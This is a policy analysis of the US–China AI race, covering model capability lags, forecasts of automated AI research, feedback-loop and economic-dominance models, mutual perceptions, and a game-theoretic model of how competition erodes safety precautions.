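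Estimates of how far Chinese models trail in hacking overall range from four to seven months. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the leaders, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI puts GLM-5.3 four months behind, while Barry puts it six to seven months behind. About five months seems a reasonable working figure, though defenders should probably plan for less.

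### Forecasts of automated research and general AI

The same two dates will matter for the automation of AI research and for artificial general intelligence. Nobody has tested either the way AISI tests hacking, so even the leader's date is a forecast. Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it wanted to build a system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the direction. OpenAI still aims to build the automated researcher by March 2028. Because the company has a reason to impress investors, that date is better evidence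 of what it is trying to do than of what will happen.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to do all the programming at an AI company, a step toward automating research. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, put this in 2027. A new model the group published at the end of 2025 put it about three years later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their forecasts part of the way back toward 2027. They now estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months.

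Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, runs two questions on general AI. The easier one requires a single system that can pass a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a test of common sense, and can learn an old video game. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028. The harder one also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and its median was October 2032. Early in 2025 that median was about 2031, so it moved later over eighteen months of rapid progress.

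*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of an expert panel in April and May 2026, gives much later dates. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. The institute warns that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

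A system could automate most AI research long before it outperformed nearly every lawyer, accountant and therapist, so the forecasts for 2028 and 2050 can both be right. The earlier milestone matters more for the race because whoever reaches it may be able to speed up everything that follows. Many dangers don't depend on general AI. Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network in April 2026, years before most of these dates.

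### Short and long timelines

If AI takes over AI research by about 2028, an American company will very probably get there first, because China will still be short of chips. For some months, only a few companies would have this capability, and their safety methods would be not much better than today's. Most of the early risk would come from how those companies and the American government behaved, and from whether the companies' systems stayed under control. China might reach the same point before legislatures had passed a law in response.

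If the same capability arrives in the late 2030s, researchers will have another decade to learn how to control such systems, and defenders will have longer to repair old software. It would also be much less certain who develops it first. Several companies in both countries might do so within weeks of each other. In that case, no company would have it alone for long, and most of the danger would come from the number of people who have it.

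Long timelines could also weaken the American position by giving China time to build its own chip supply. If dangerous capabilities arrive in 2032, the United States could still have a large advantage, since even optimistic projections leave Huawei far behind Nvidia in 2030. By 2050, China would have had decades to develop its own memory and chipmaking equipment, and today's ratio would be almost useless for judging who was ahead.

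More Chinese chips would not necessarily shorten the sole-possession period. In the lag formula from the previous section, a tenfold American advantage and 15-fold annual growth in effective compute give a lag of about ten months. Suppose that by the 2030s the advantage has fallen to fourfold, but growth has also slowed to fivefold a year. The lag is still about ten months:

ln(4) / ln(5) ≈ 0.86 years.

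If timelines are long because progress is slow, the slower pace could cancel out much of what China gains from having more chips. If they are long because a hard problem remains unsolved while compute keeps growing quickly, the United States would lose more of its lead because China would keep more of that gain.

Timelines therefore affect the case for chip controls. Controls that hold China back through 2028 are most valuable if the decisive systems arrive by then, because China would have little time to replace the chips it couldn't buy. If those systems arrive in the 2040s, there is more reason to worry that the controls will have strengthened China's chip industry by then. Repairing software faster would help on either timeline.

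## What a lead of months could be turned into

In most industries a lead of five to nine months would hardly matter. The argument that it could be decisive in AI has four steps: AI systems take over the work of building better AI; progress speeds up; the company that automated its research first pulls away from the rest; and that company's government turns the better AI into military or economic power that no rival can match.

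### Seven months at four times the speed

At the frontier's present pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a seven-month lead is worth

14 × 7/12 ≈ 8 points.

Suppose that an American company automates its research and its models then improve four times as fast. Seven months later, a Chinese company reaches the level at which the American one sped up. By then the American company is ahead by

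4 × 14 × 7/12 ≈ 33 points.

That is more than two years of progress at today's pace. For comparison, 27 points separate Kimi K3 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in June 2024.

What happens next depends on how long the faster pace lasts and whether the Chinese company gets it too. The table shows the gap in ECI points:

| Months since the leader sped up | Each side speeds up for seven months only | Both sides speed up for good | Only the leader speeds up |
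|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 14 | 8 | 33 | 57 |
| 21 | 8 | 33 | 82 |

A burst of fast progress would not by itself give the leader lasting dominance. If both companies speed up permanently, the gap in capability becomes four times as large as before but then stops growing, and the Chinese company still reaches each level seven months after the American one. The gap keeps growing only if the Chinese company can't automate its own research, or if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

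### How much AI research AI now does

The first step has clearly begun, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic compared the model's research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

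Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect these figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and a company can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An influential METR experiment in 2025 had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

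The models' abilities are also uneven. They generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, such as making a program run faster, but they often fail at complicated debugging. At OpenAI, people still set the direction of research.

### Whether progress feeds on itself

Better AI helps researchers find more efficient training methods, and better methods produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

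return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much compute to train a model of the same ability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 comes from Epoch's data on how ECI scores rise with compute, and it means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

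Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If productivity really has quadrupled since then, the gain per point is

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. That is well short of 15%, even on Anthropic's generous figure. Passing the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain in productivity over those 16 points.

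A loop below the threshold still speeds things up. At 9%, each gain in efficiency produces a second gain 0.56 times as large (0.087 × 6.5), which produces a third 0.56 times as large as the second, and so on. The total is

1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

times the original gain. In this model, AI could more than double what human researchers achieve without progress ever running away.

The 15% threshold is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. If research effort still triples, tenfold efficiency growth would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so Anthropic's 9% would exceed it. METR's survey figures, spread over the same 16 points, give only 2% to 4%, below both thresholds. If OpenAI's 100-fold increase is typical, research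 effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

Most likely, the loop was too weak to sustain itself in late 2026 but was getting stronger. Epoch still fits the frontier since September 2024 with a straight line, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. According to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast without this amplification. Anyone waiting for the ECI line to bend might therefore notice the amplification late.

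### What could stop the acceleration

Chips are the most obvious limit. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments rather than the final training of models. A company with a million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Some new training methods also seem to help mainly in very large training runs, so the company might have to build more data centers before it could benefit from a discovery. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

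A shortage of chips slows the leader's acceleration, but it doesn't help China catch up, because a follower with a tenth of the compute can run far fewer experiments and would probably accelerate even less.

AI may also improve only the parts of the work it is good at. Suppose training a model has two stages, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the first. Cutting that stage's compute to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Eliminating the stage's remaining compute saves only another 5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and it would look like the first column of the table above, in which the gap jumps to 33 points and then returns to 8.

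They also think that progress could speed up on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, while messier abilities improve at the old pace. That would limit the effect on the wider economy. But hacking could be among the skills that speed up, because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. A leader could therefore gain a large advantage in hacking from an acceleration that did little for medicine or manufacturing.

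### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson makes the economic case for lasting advantage in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world completely. Davidson asks whether a country could gain one through economic growth, without attacking anyone.

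He starts from the fact that AI could let an economy turn its output into more workers, by building chips and robots. More workers would produce more output, and so more chips and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. In Davidson's simple version,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Take two economies of sizes 2 and 1. If both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays exactly twice as large. Now let each one's growth rate be 1% for every unit of size, so that the larger starts at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%. The ratio reaches 3 to 1 after 25 years, 6 to 1 after 40 and 51 to 1 after 49. In year 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much at all.

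Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. A lead in AI might first raise the American share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States would also have to replace foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers depend on. Davidson thinks a country growing that fast might accept the temporary loss.

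The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology, and not only its AI models. Even if the United States had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to a German manufacturer, for example, and their systems would show its staff how to build better robots, which Germany would then have. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid very profitable sales by its own companies, which might lose those customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies, which together already produce over half of world output, to extend their chip controls against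 authoritarian countries.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks, spying and copying happen at human speed, so a country whose AI was doing its research could move on before its rivals had used what they stole. The commenter estimates the head start needed as "Years definitely, months maybe". The argument is stronger for software than for robots and power stations, which the leader also has to build at the speed of factories and construction crews.

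### A simulation of short head starts

Sytsma (2026) tests the claim directly in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a paper for RAND, an American research organization. He simulates a leader and a follower for 20 years after a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In his model, better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and saturated markets narrow the gap between the two economies. Because nobody knows how strong most of these effects would be, he draws their values at random thousands of times.

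The follower catches up in about a fifth of the simulations, however long the head start. With a three-month head start, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's by year 20 in 39% to 46% of simulations, depending on how quickly investment adjusts. With a 24-month head start, eight times as long, that share is 58% to 62%, only a third to a half higher.

These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for one number, which describes whether a lead in AI technology shrinks or grows by itself. He draws it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so five in eight runs assume an explosion from the start. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that companies can use it reliably and keep it under control. The percentages are therefore not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts.

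Of the extreme outcomes, 96% involve an explosion, and those cases take about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap. Nearly all the others come from the leader spending its extra income on hardware. In this model, a few months' lead rarely becomes overwhelming unless AI progress feeds on itself, and even then the leader has to stay ahead for years.

### Which country would make better use of AI

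Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments are focused on the wrong contest. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which change many industries at once. He argues in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that they affect national power mainly by raising productivity over the long run. Those gains depend less on who invents a technology than on how widely the rest of the economy adopts it. If he is right, a seven-month lead matters little, because adoption takes decades.

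Ding told The Wire China, however, that the United States is better at spreading important technologies, so his argument doesn't favor China. An article on the news site Minval.az gives some reasons. American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek's models had no systems for collecting the necessary data. Many rural ones still keep patient records on paper, while 95% of American doctors use electronic records.

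Other analysts think China is ahead. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that it may lead by years in putting AI to work in factories, ports and power grids. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* points to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Its original developer, Peter Steinberger, said that some American companies might fire people for using it, while many Chinese companies might fire them for not using it. The Minval.az article cites the same product as evidence for the opposite view, because enthusiasm in China faded once users ran into security flaws and poor results.

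Surveys from 2025 don't consistently show either country clearly ahead in AI adoption. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports Microsoft's finding that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI in late 2025, compared with 15.4% in China. China would still have more users, at 150 million to 58 million. A McKinsey survey earlier that year found almost equal use, at 57% in North America and 56% in Greater China, and more regular use at work in China.

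China has an advantage if AI's benefits depend on building things. In The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang writes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electrical generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200. A country with weaker models but plenty of power and factories might get more out of each model, particularly in robotics. China's shortage of chips would still limit how many models and robots it could run at once.

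### How long armed forces take

Armed forces adopt new technology slowly as well. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Most military AI systems need a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told the publication that most projects get stuck between a working prototype and a system that commanders trust. These projects need clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who is responsible, and their systems have to work with older equipment.

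A government may not be able to use its own country's best model. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse. If both militaries need years to adopt a model, the seven-month gap between the two countries' models may matter less than which military adopts them faster.

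Hacking is the main exception, because an intelligence agency can use a better hacking model without building a new aircraft or retraining an army. Jim Mitre writes in *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that most of the AI advances that matter for security are currently in hacking, and that biology and codebreaking may follow. He expects discoveries to spread quickly to rivals, and wants Washington to get better at turning them into defenses and weapons before that happens. A few months would be enough to break into many networks or to repair many of one's own. Access gained by breaking in could outlast the lead, though the victims might find and remove it.

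### The weakest step and the value of being first

The last step, from capability to lasting power, is the weakest. Even a leader whose pace of progress had quadrupled would still have to build factories, reorganize an army and stop its own companies from selling what they had made, all before its rivals copied the technology. No current evidence suggests that anyone could do this within months. The second step, in which progress speeds up, is uncertain. AI is probably not yet improving itself fast enough, but that could change within a few model generations, and a large enough acceleration would give the leader much more time for everything else.

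For economic and most military purposes, one month more or less at the frontier is probably worth little. Yet American officials often talk as if every step from a short lead to a lasting advantage were certain. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the industrial revolution, when the countries that industrialized first pulled away from the rest. That divergence took generations and, as Ding argues, it depended on machinery spreading through whole economies.

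China has bet more heavily on adoption, while the United States, according to JPMorganChase, is betting that the most capable models will bring an advantage no rival can overcome. China loses little by reaching each level seven months late if progress stays steady, but it could lose far more if each advance starts to speed up the next. A government that saw only a 5% chance of that acceleration might still put a very high value on being first, or on making sure that nobody else was. It would also have reason to hurry, because Sytsma finds that a follower can do much more to change the outcome while the gap is still small.

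## What each side believes about the other

How much a government hurries depends on how close it thinks its rival is, and it is usually guessing. One of the worst guesses so far came after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

### What people concluded from DeepSeek-R1

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, a week after R1's release (Lynskey, *LLM History Series*). Many investors had concluded that if a Chinese start-up could match OpenAI cheaply, the world would need far fewer chips. The American investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

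Much of the shock came from a price. In its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of training on Nvidia H800s, a chip weakened for the Chinese market, and assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

DeepSeek explained that its figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run, but many people took it for the cost of the whole project. If the company used nine-tenths of its research compute for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, the total would have been about $56 million, not counting staff or the extra training for R1.

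The prediction about chips soon proved wrong, as the world's stock of AI chips nearly tripled during 2025. The fear that China was about to overtake the United States was also mostly wrong, because it treated one very good release as a trend. That release, R1, came within about two months of the American trend, but the lag then grew for more than a year. In May 2025, the security intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) put the lag at three to six months and judged that China was unlikely to overtake the United States for good on the schedule it wanted.

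Chinese experts also exaggerate how much changed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. On Epoch's index, the longest gap since 2023 was 14 months and the average was seven, so both of his figures make the jump look bigger than it was.

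Washington had a second shock in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, staff writer Aqib Zakaria described everyone in the American AI community as "a little bit afraid". Some of the alarm may have come from the Artificial Analysis index, which put K3 little more than a month behind, but Epoch's index still put the lag at about five months. By November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall nine months behind. Reported leads had gone from weeks to nine months between July and November, much faster than the models could plausibly have changed.

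### Six claims about Chinese strength

In December 2026 Qian examined six claims that Americans use to argue that they can't risk slowing down. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and three concern outputs (commercialization, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy). She argues that the claims are often wrong, and that many of the strengths they describe do little for progress at the frontier anyway.

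Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research Qian cites. Chinese companies have trouble luring such researchers back because they offer less compute and roughly an eighth of the pay. People discussing talent point to researchers who did return to China, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

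China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Qian argues that spare power can't replace missing chips. A rough calculation supports her. Even if each of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China needed 3 kilowatts, about twice what an H100 draws with its server and cooling, together they would need 5.4 gigawatts, less than 0.3% of the generating capacity China has added since 2020.

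The claim that China has a data advantage rests on its surveillance system and its companies' access to Chinese platforms. However, only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and the large social platforms WeChat and Rednote block other companies' crawlers. Developers in both countries therefore pretrain on largely the same, mostly Western, web data. Pretraining is also a smaller part of the work than it used to be. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis projection that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026. Post-training needs specialized data, which Chinese developers still buy.

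The other three claims rest on real Chinese successes, though these are easy to overrate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and China Daily reports that no other model there handled more. But those figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Chinese developers still earn far less than American ones. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* reports that at least 72 local governments had deployed DeepSeek's models by early 2025. Months later, analysts found that institutions had mostly put such models on stand-alone machines without connecting them to their other software, according to Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ*, a Russian version of a Foreign Affairs essay.

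Qian tests each claim against a slowdown that might last months, and she is probably right over that period, but some of these strengths could matter much more over ten years. The research on talent followed people who had already emigrated, so it missed every graduate who stayed in China. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes more than 40% of the world's AI papers to researchers in China. Paper counts are a poor measure of quality, but a large supply of researchers and electricity would be more useful if the chip shortage eased in the 2030s.

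The Chinese state also holds much data that private companies can't easily get. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that using this data to train AI could give Chinese developers a meaningful advantage. The data would probably help most in factories, hospitals and power grids, for which the government wants to build special datasets.

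*Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes a cycle for open-weight models in which wide use leads to improvements and the improvements bring more users. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A downloaded model sends nothing back to Alibaba, so the company learns only from what its users publish or report. The gain in influence is easier to see. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3.

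Qian thinks the six claims persist more because of anxiety about losing than because of evidence, and that this anxiety will make "get ahead first" a permanent argument against slowing down. An official could reply that it is sensible to lean toward the worrying estimate if being overtaken would do more harm than hurrying unnecessarily. That is reasonable up to a point, but the same reply applies whether the lead is seven, 12 or 24 months, and it assumes that nothing is lost when hurried developers skip testing.

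### Whether Beijing is racing toward general AI

The numerical targets in China's AI Plus policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, are for adoption. The government wants use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here*, Sheehan gives reasons to doubt that the policy will work, including cash-strapped local governments and weak private investment.

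The five-year plan that China's legislature passed in March 2026 extends AI Plus to science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The plan mentions general AI in part of one sentence. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government encourages several technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The state news agency Xinhua translates the term as "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

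Trivium China says China's five-year plan is the first major national policy document to refer explicitly to AGI, but thinks the plan's word "exploring" shows that Beijing isn't yet convinced that building ever larger models is the only way to reach it. In the LessWrong discussion of *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant objects that the Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose" AI. Another answer is that five-year plans carry more weight because officials' promotions usually depend on them.

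The plan's general tone is just as hard to read. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank in Washington, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the tone "remarkably subdued". They could both be right, since most of the plan's AI passages deal with ordinary uses. But the government also wants feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which points toward frontier AI because hospitals and factories would hardly need such clusters for their own software.

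Some company leaders are much more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and that the final goal was superintelligence. Yang has also described AGI as Moonshot's aim. Such talk attracts investors and staff in China, as in California, but these companies also spend scarce compute on very large models.

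Specialists disagree about how to combine these signals. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing thinks the dominant power may not be the one with the best model, and so favors models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export. A writer in *American Affairs* warns against assuming that China has settled for second best, because the state may sincerely believe that applications matter more. Chorzempa thinks the rivals are more alike, noting that both governments' plans aim to speed up AI development and describe it as strategic competition, and that Beijing's includes military phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions".

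At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, encouraged open source and called for AI to stay "always under human control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says the speech is Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She isn't sure he means what AI safety researchers mean by it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the praise of openness in isolation, because Beijing routinely insists on both development and security and hasn't decided how to balance them for open-weight models.

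Most likely, Beijing wants AI used everywhere, lets companies pursue AGI and has not decided how much to commit to AGI itself. A secret state project is possible, but it would need chips that Chinese developers are already short of. The Chinese leadership could change its mind as quickly as Washington did after DeepSeek released R1, for example if an American company visibly automated its research.

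### How American aims look from China

BIS justified its chip controls by their effect on China's military, but scholars at Fudan University interpret them differently. They say the first Trump administration treated AI as one strategic technology among several, the Biden administration aimed its chip controls at frontier AI capability itself, and the second Trump administration has extended the competition to the whole AI ecosystem and the whole world.

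They can cite many American statements. In September 2022, weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in certain technologies the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Amodei used nearly the same words in 2026. The Trump administration's plan is titled "Winning the Race" and aims for unchallenged dominance. None of these statements answers Qian's question about how far ahead is far enough. Without a stated lead at which the controls would end, Beijing has little reason to expect a reward for holding back.

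In Shanghai, Xi urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He was also courting developing countries, which have their own reasons to dislike American controls. At home, officials use American policy as a precedent. The five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China less dependent on foreign technology. An article in the Communist Party journal Study Times defended the phrase by citing American and European chip subsidies, according to Trivium China.

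The Chinese reading overlooks how often Washington has compromised. The US resumed H20 sales to get industrial materials and approved the much stronger H200, which it probably would not have done if it were determined to hold China back whatever the consequences. But an official in Beijing could just as easily see those reversals as proof that China could lose access to American chips at any time.

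### Secrecy and the missile gap

Americans have misjudged a technological rival before. After Sputnik, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs helped intelligence analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers by September 1961. The United States had been ahead, and it went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

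The comparison with the Cold War missile gap is imperfect. Most American officials today believe, correctly, that their country leads, and anyone can test a released Chinese model, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile. But satellites could settle the missile question by photographing launch sites, while a photograph of a data center gives some idea of its computing power but not of how capable the model inside is.

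Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has warned that public comparisons flatter China. The gap "may in fact be widening", he said in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, because American companies have many models that they haven't released. Secrecy can mislead each side's insiders too, since they know their own unreleased models but only the rival's public ones. Suppose that the true lag is seven months, and that American companies wait three months before releasing a model while Chinese companies wait one:

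| Who compares | American model | Chinese model | Apparent lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| American insider | unreleased | public | 8 |
| Outside analyst | public | public | 5 |
| Chinese insider | public | unreleased | 4 |

The American overestimates how safe the lead is, and the Chinese insider thinks China is closer than it is. People can also overcorrect for secrecy. An American official might start from the public gap of five months, add the three-month American delay, and then subtract six months of progress that they wrongly assume China is hiding. That official would put the lead at only two months.

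Hidden chips add to the confusion. Epoch's range for smuggling means that China could have had anywhere from 1.4 million to 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In the lag formula used earlier, with 15-fold annual growth, that difference is worth nearly three months:

ln(2.7 / 1.4) / ln(15) ≈ 0.24 years.

Chinese companies with smuggled chips have every reason to hide them, and American companies that want tighter controls gain when China seems close.

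Forecasters have also underestimated China. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the American think tank IAPS expected a Chinese model of that level in February 2027, and a Zhipu co-founder told Elon Musk that one would arrive by the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Both forecasts were too late for one important skill. By August 2026, GLM-5.3 was building working exploits almost as often as the April version of Mythos, although no Chinese model had yet matched Mythos's estimated general ability.

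## Why competition can reduce safety

A developer that is confident in its lead can slow down to test its systems, but one that fears being overtaken may skip the tests, even if it knows that an accident would hurt everyone, including itself. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. The models help show which assumptions the usual arguments about racing depend on, but they are far too simple to predict what Anthropic or DeepSeek will do.

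### Two teams and one prize

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The risk depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

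A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it minds the rival winning. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore prefers to undercut the leader when

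s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The most caution the leader can afford is

s = min(1, Δ/e),

which matches the formula in the paper. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The follower would then get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by undercutting, so it has no reason to cut corners further. Other values give these risks of disaster:

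| Lead (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

In a tie, each team keeps trying to win by taking fewer precautions than the other, until neither takes any and both can expect a payoff of zero. If both had taken every precaution and let a coin toss decide the winner, each could have expected at least 0.5. But either team could then have won outright by being very slightly less careful, and the other would have done the same in response.

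The formula uses the follower's e because the leader only has to keep the follower from undercutting it. In the US–China race, this means American developers can be more cautious if Beijing is less afraid of an American victory. Official talk of unchallenged dominance probably has the opposite effect.

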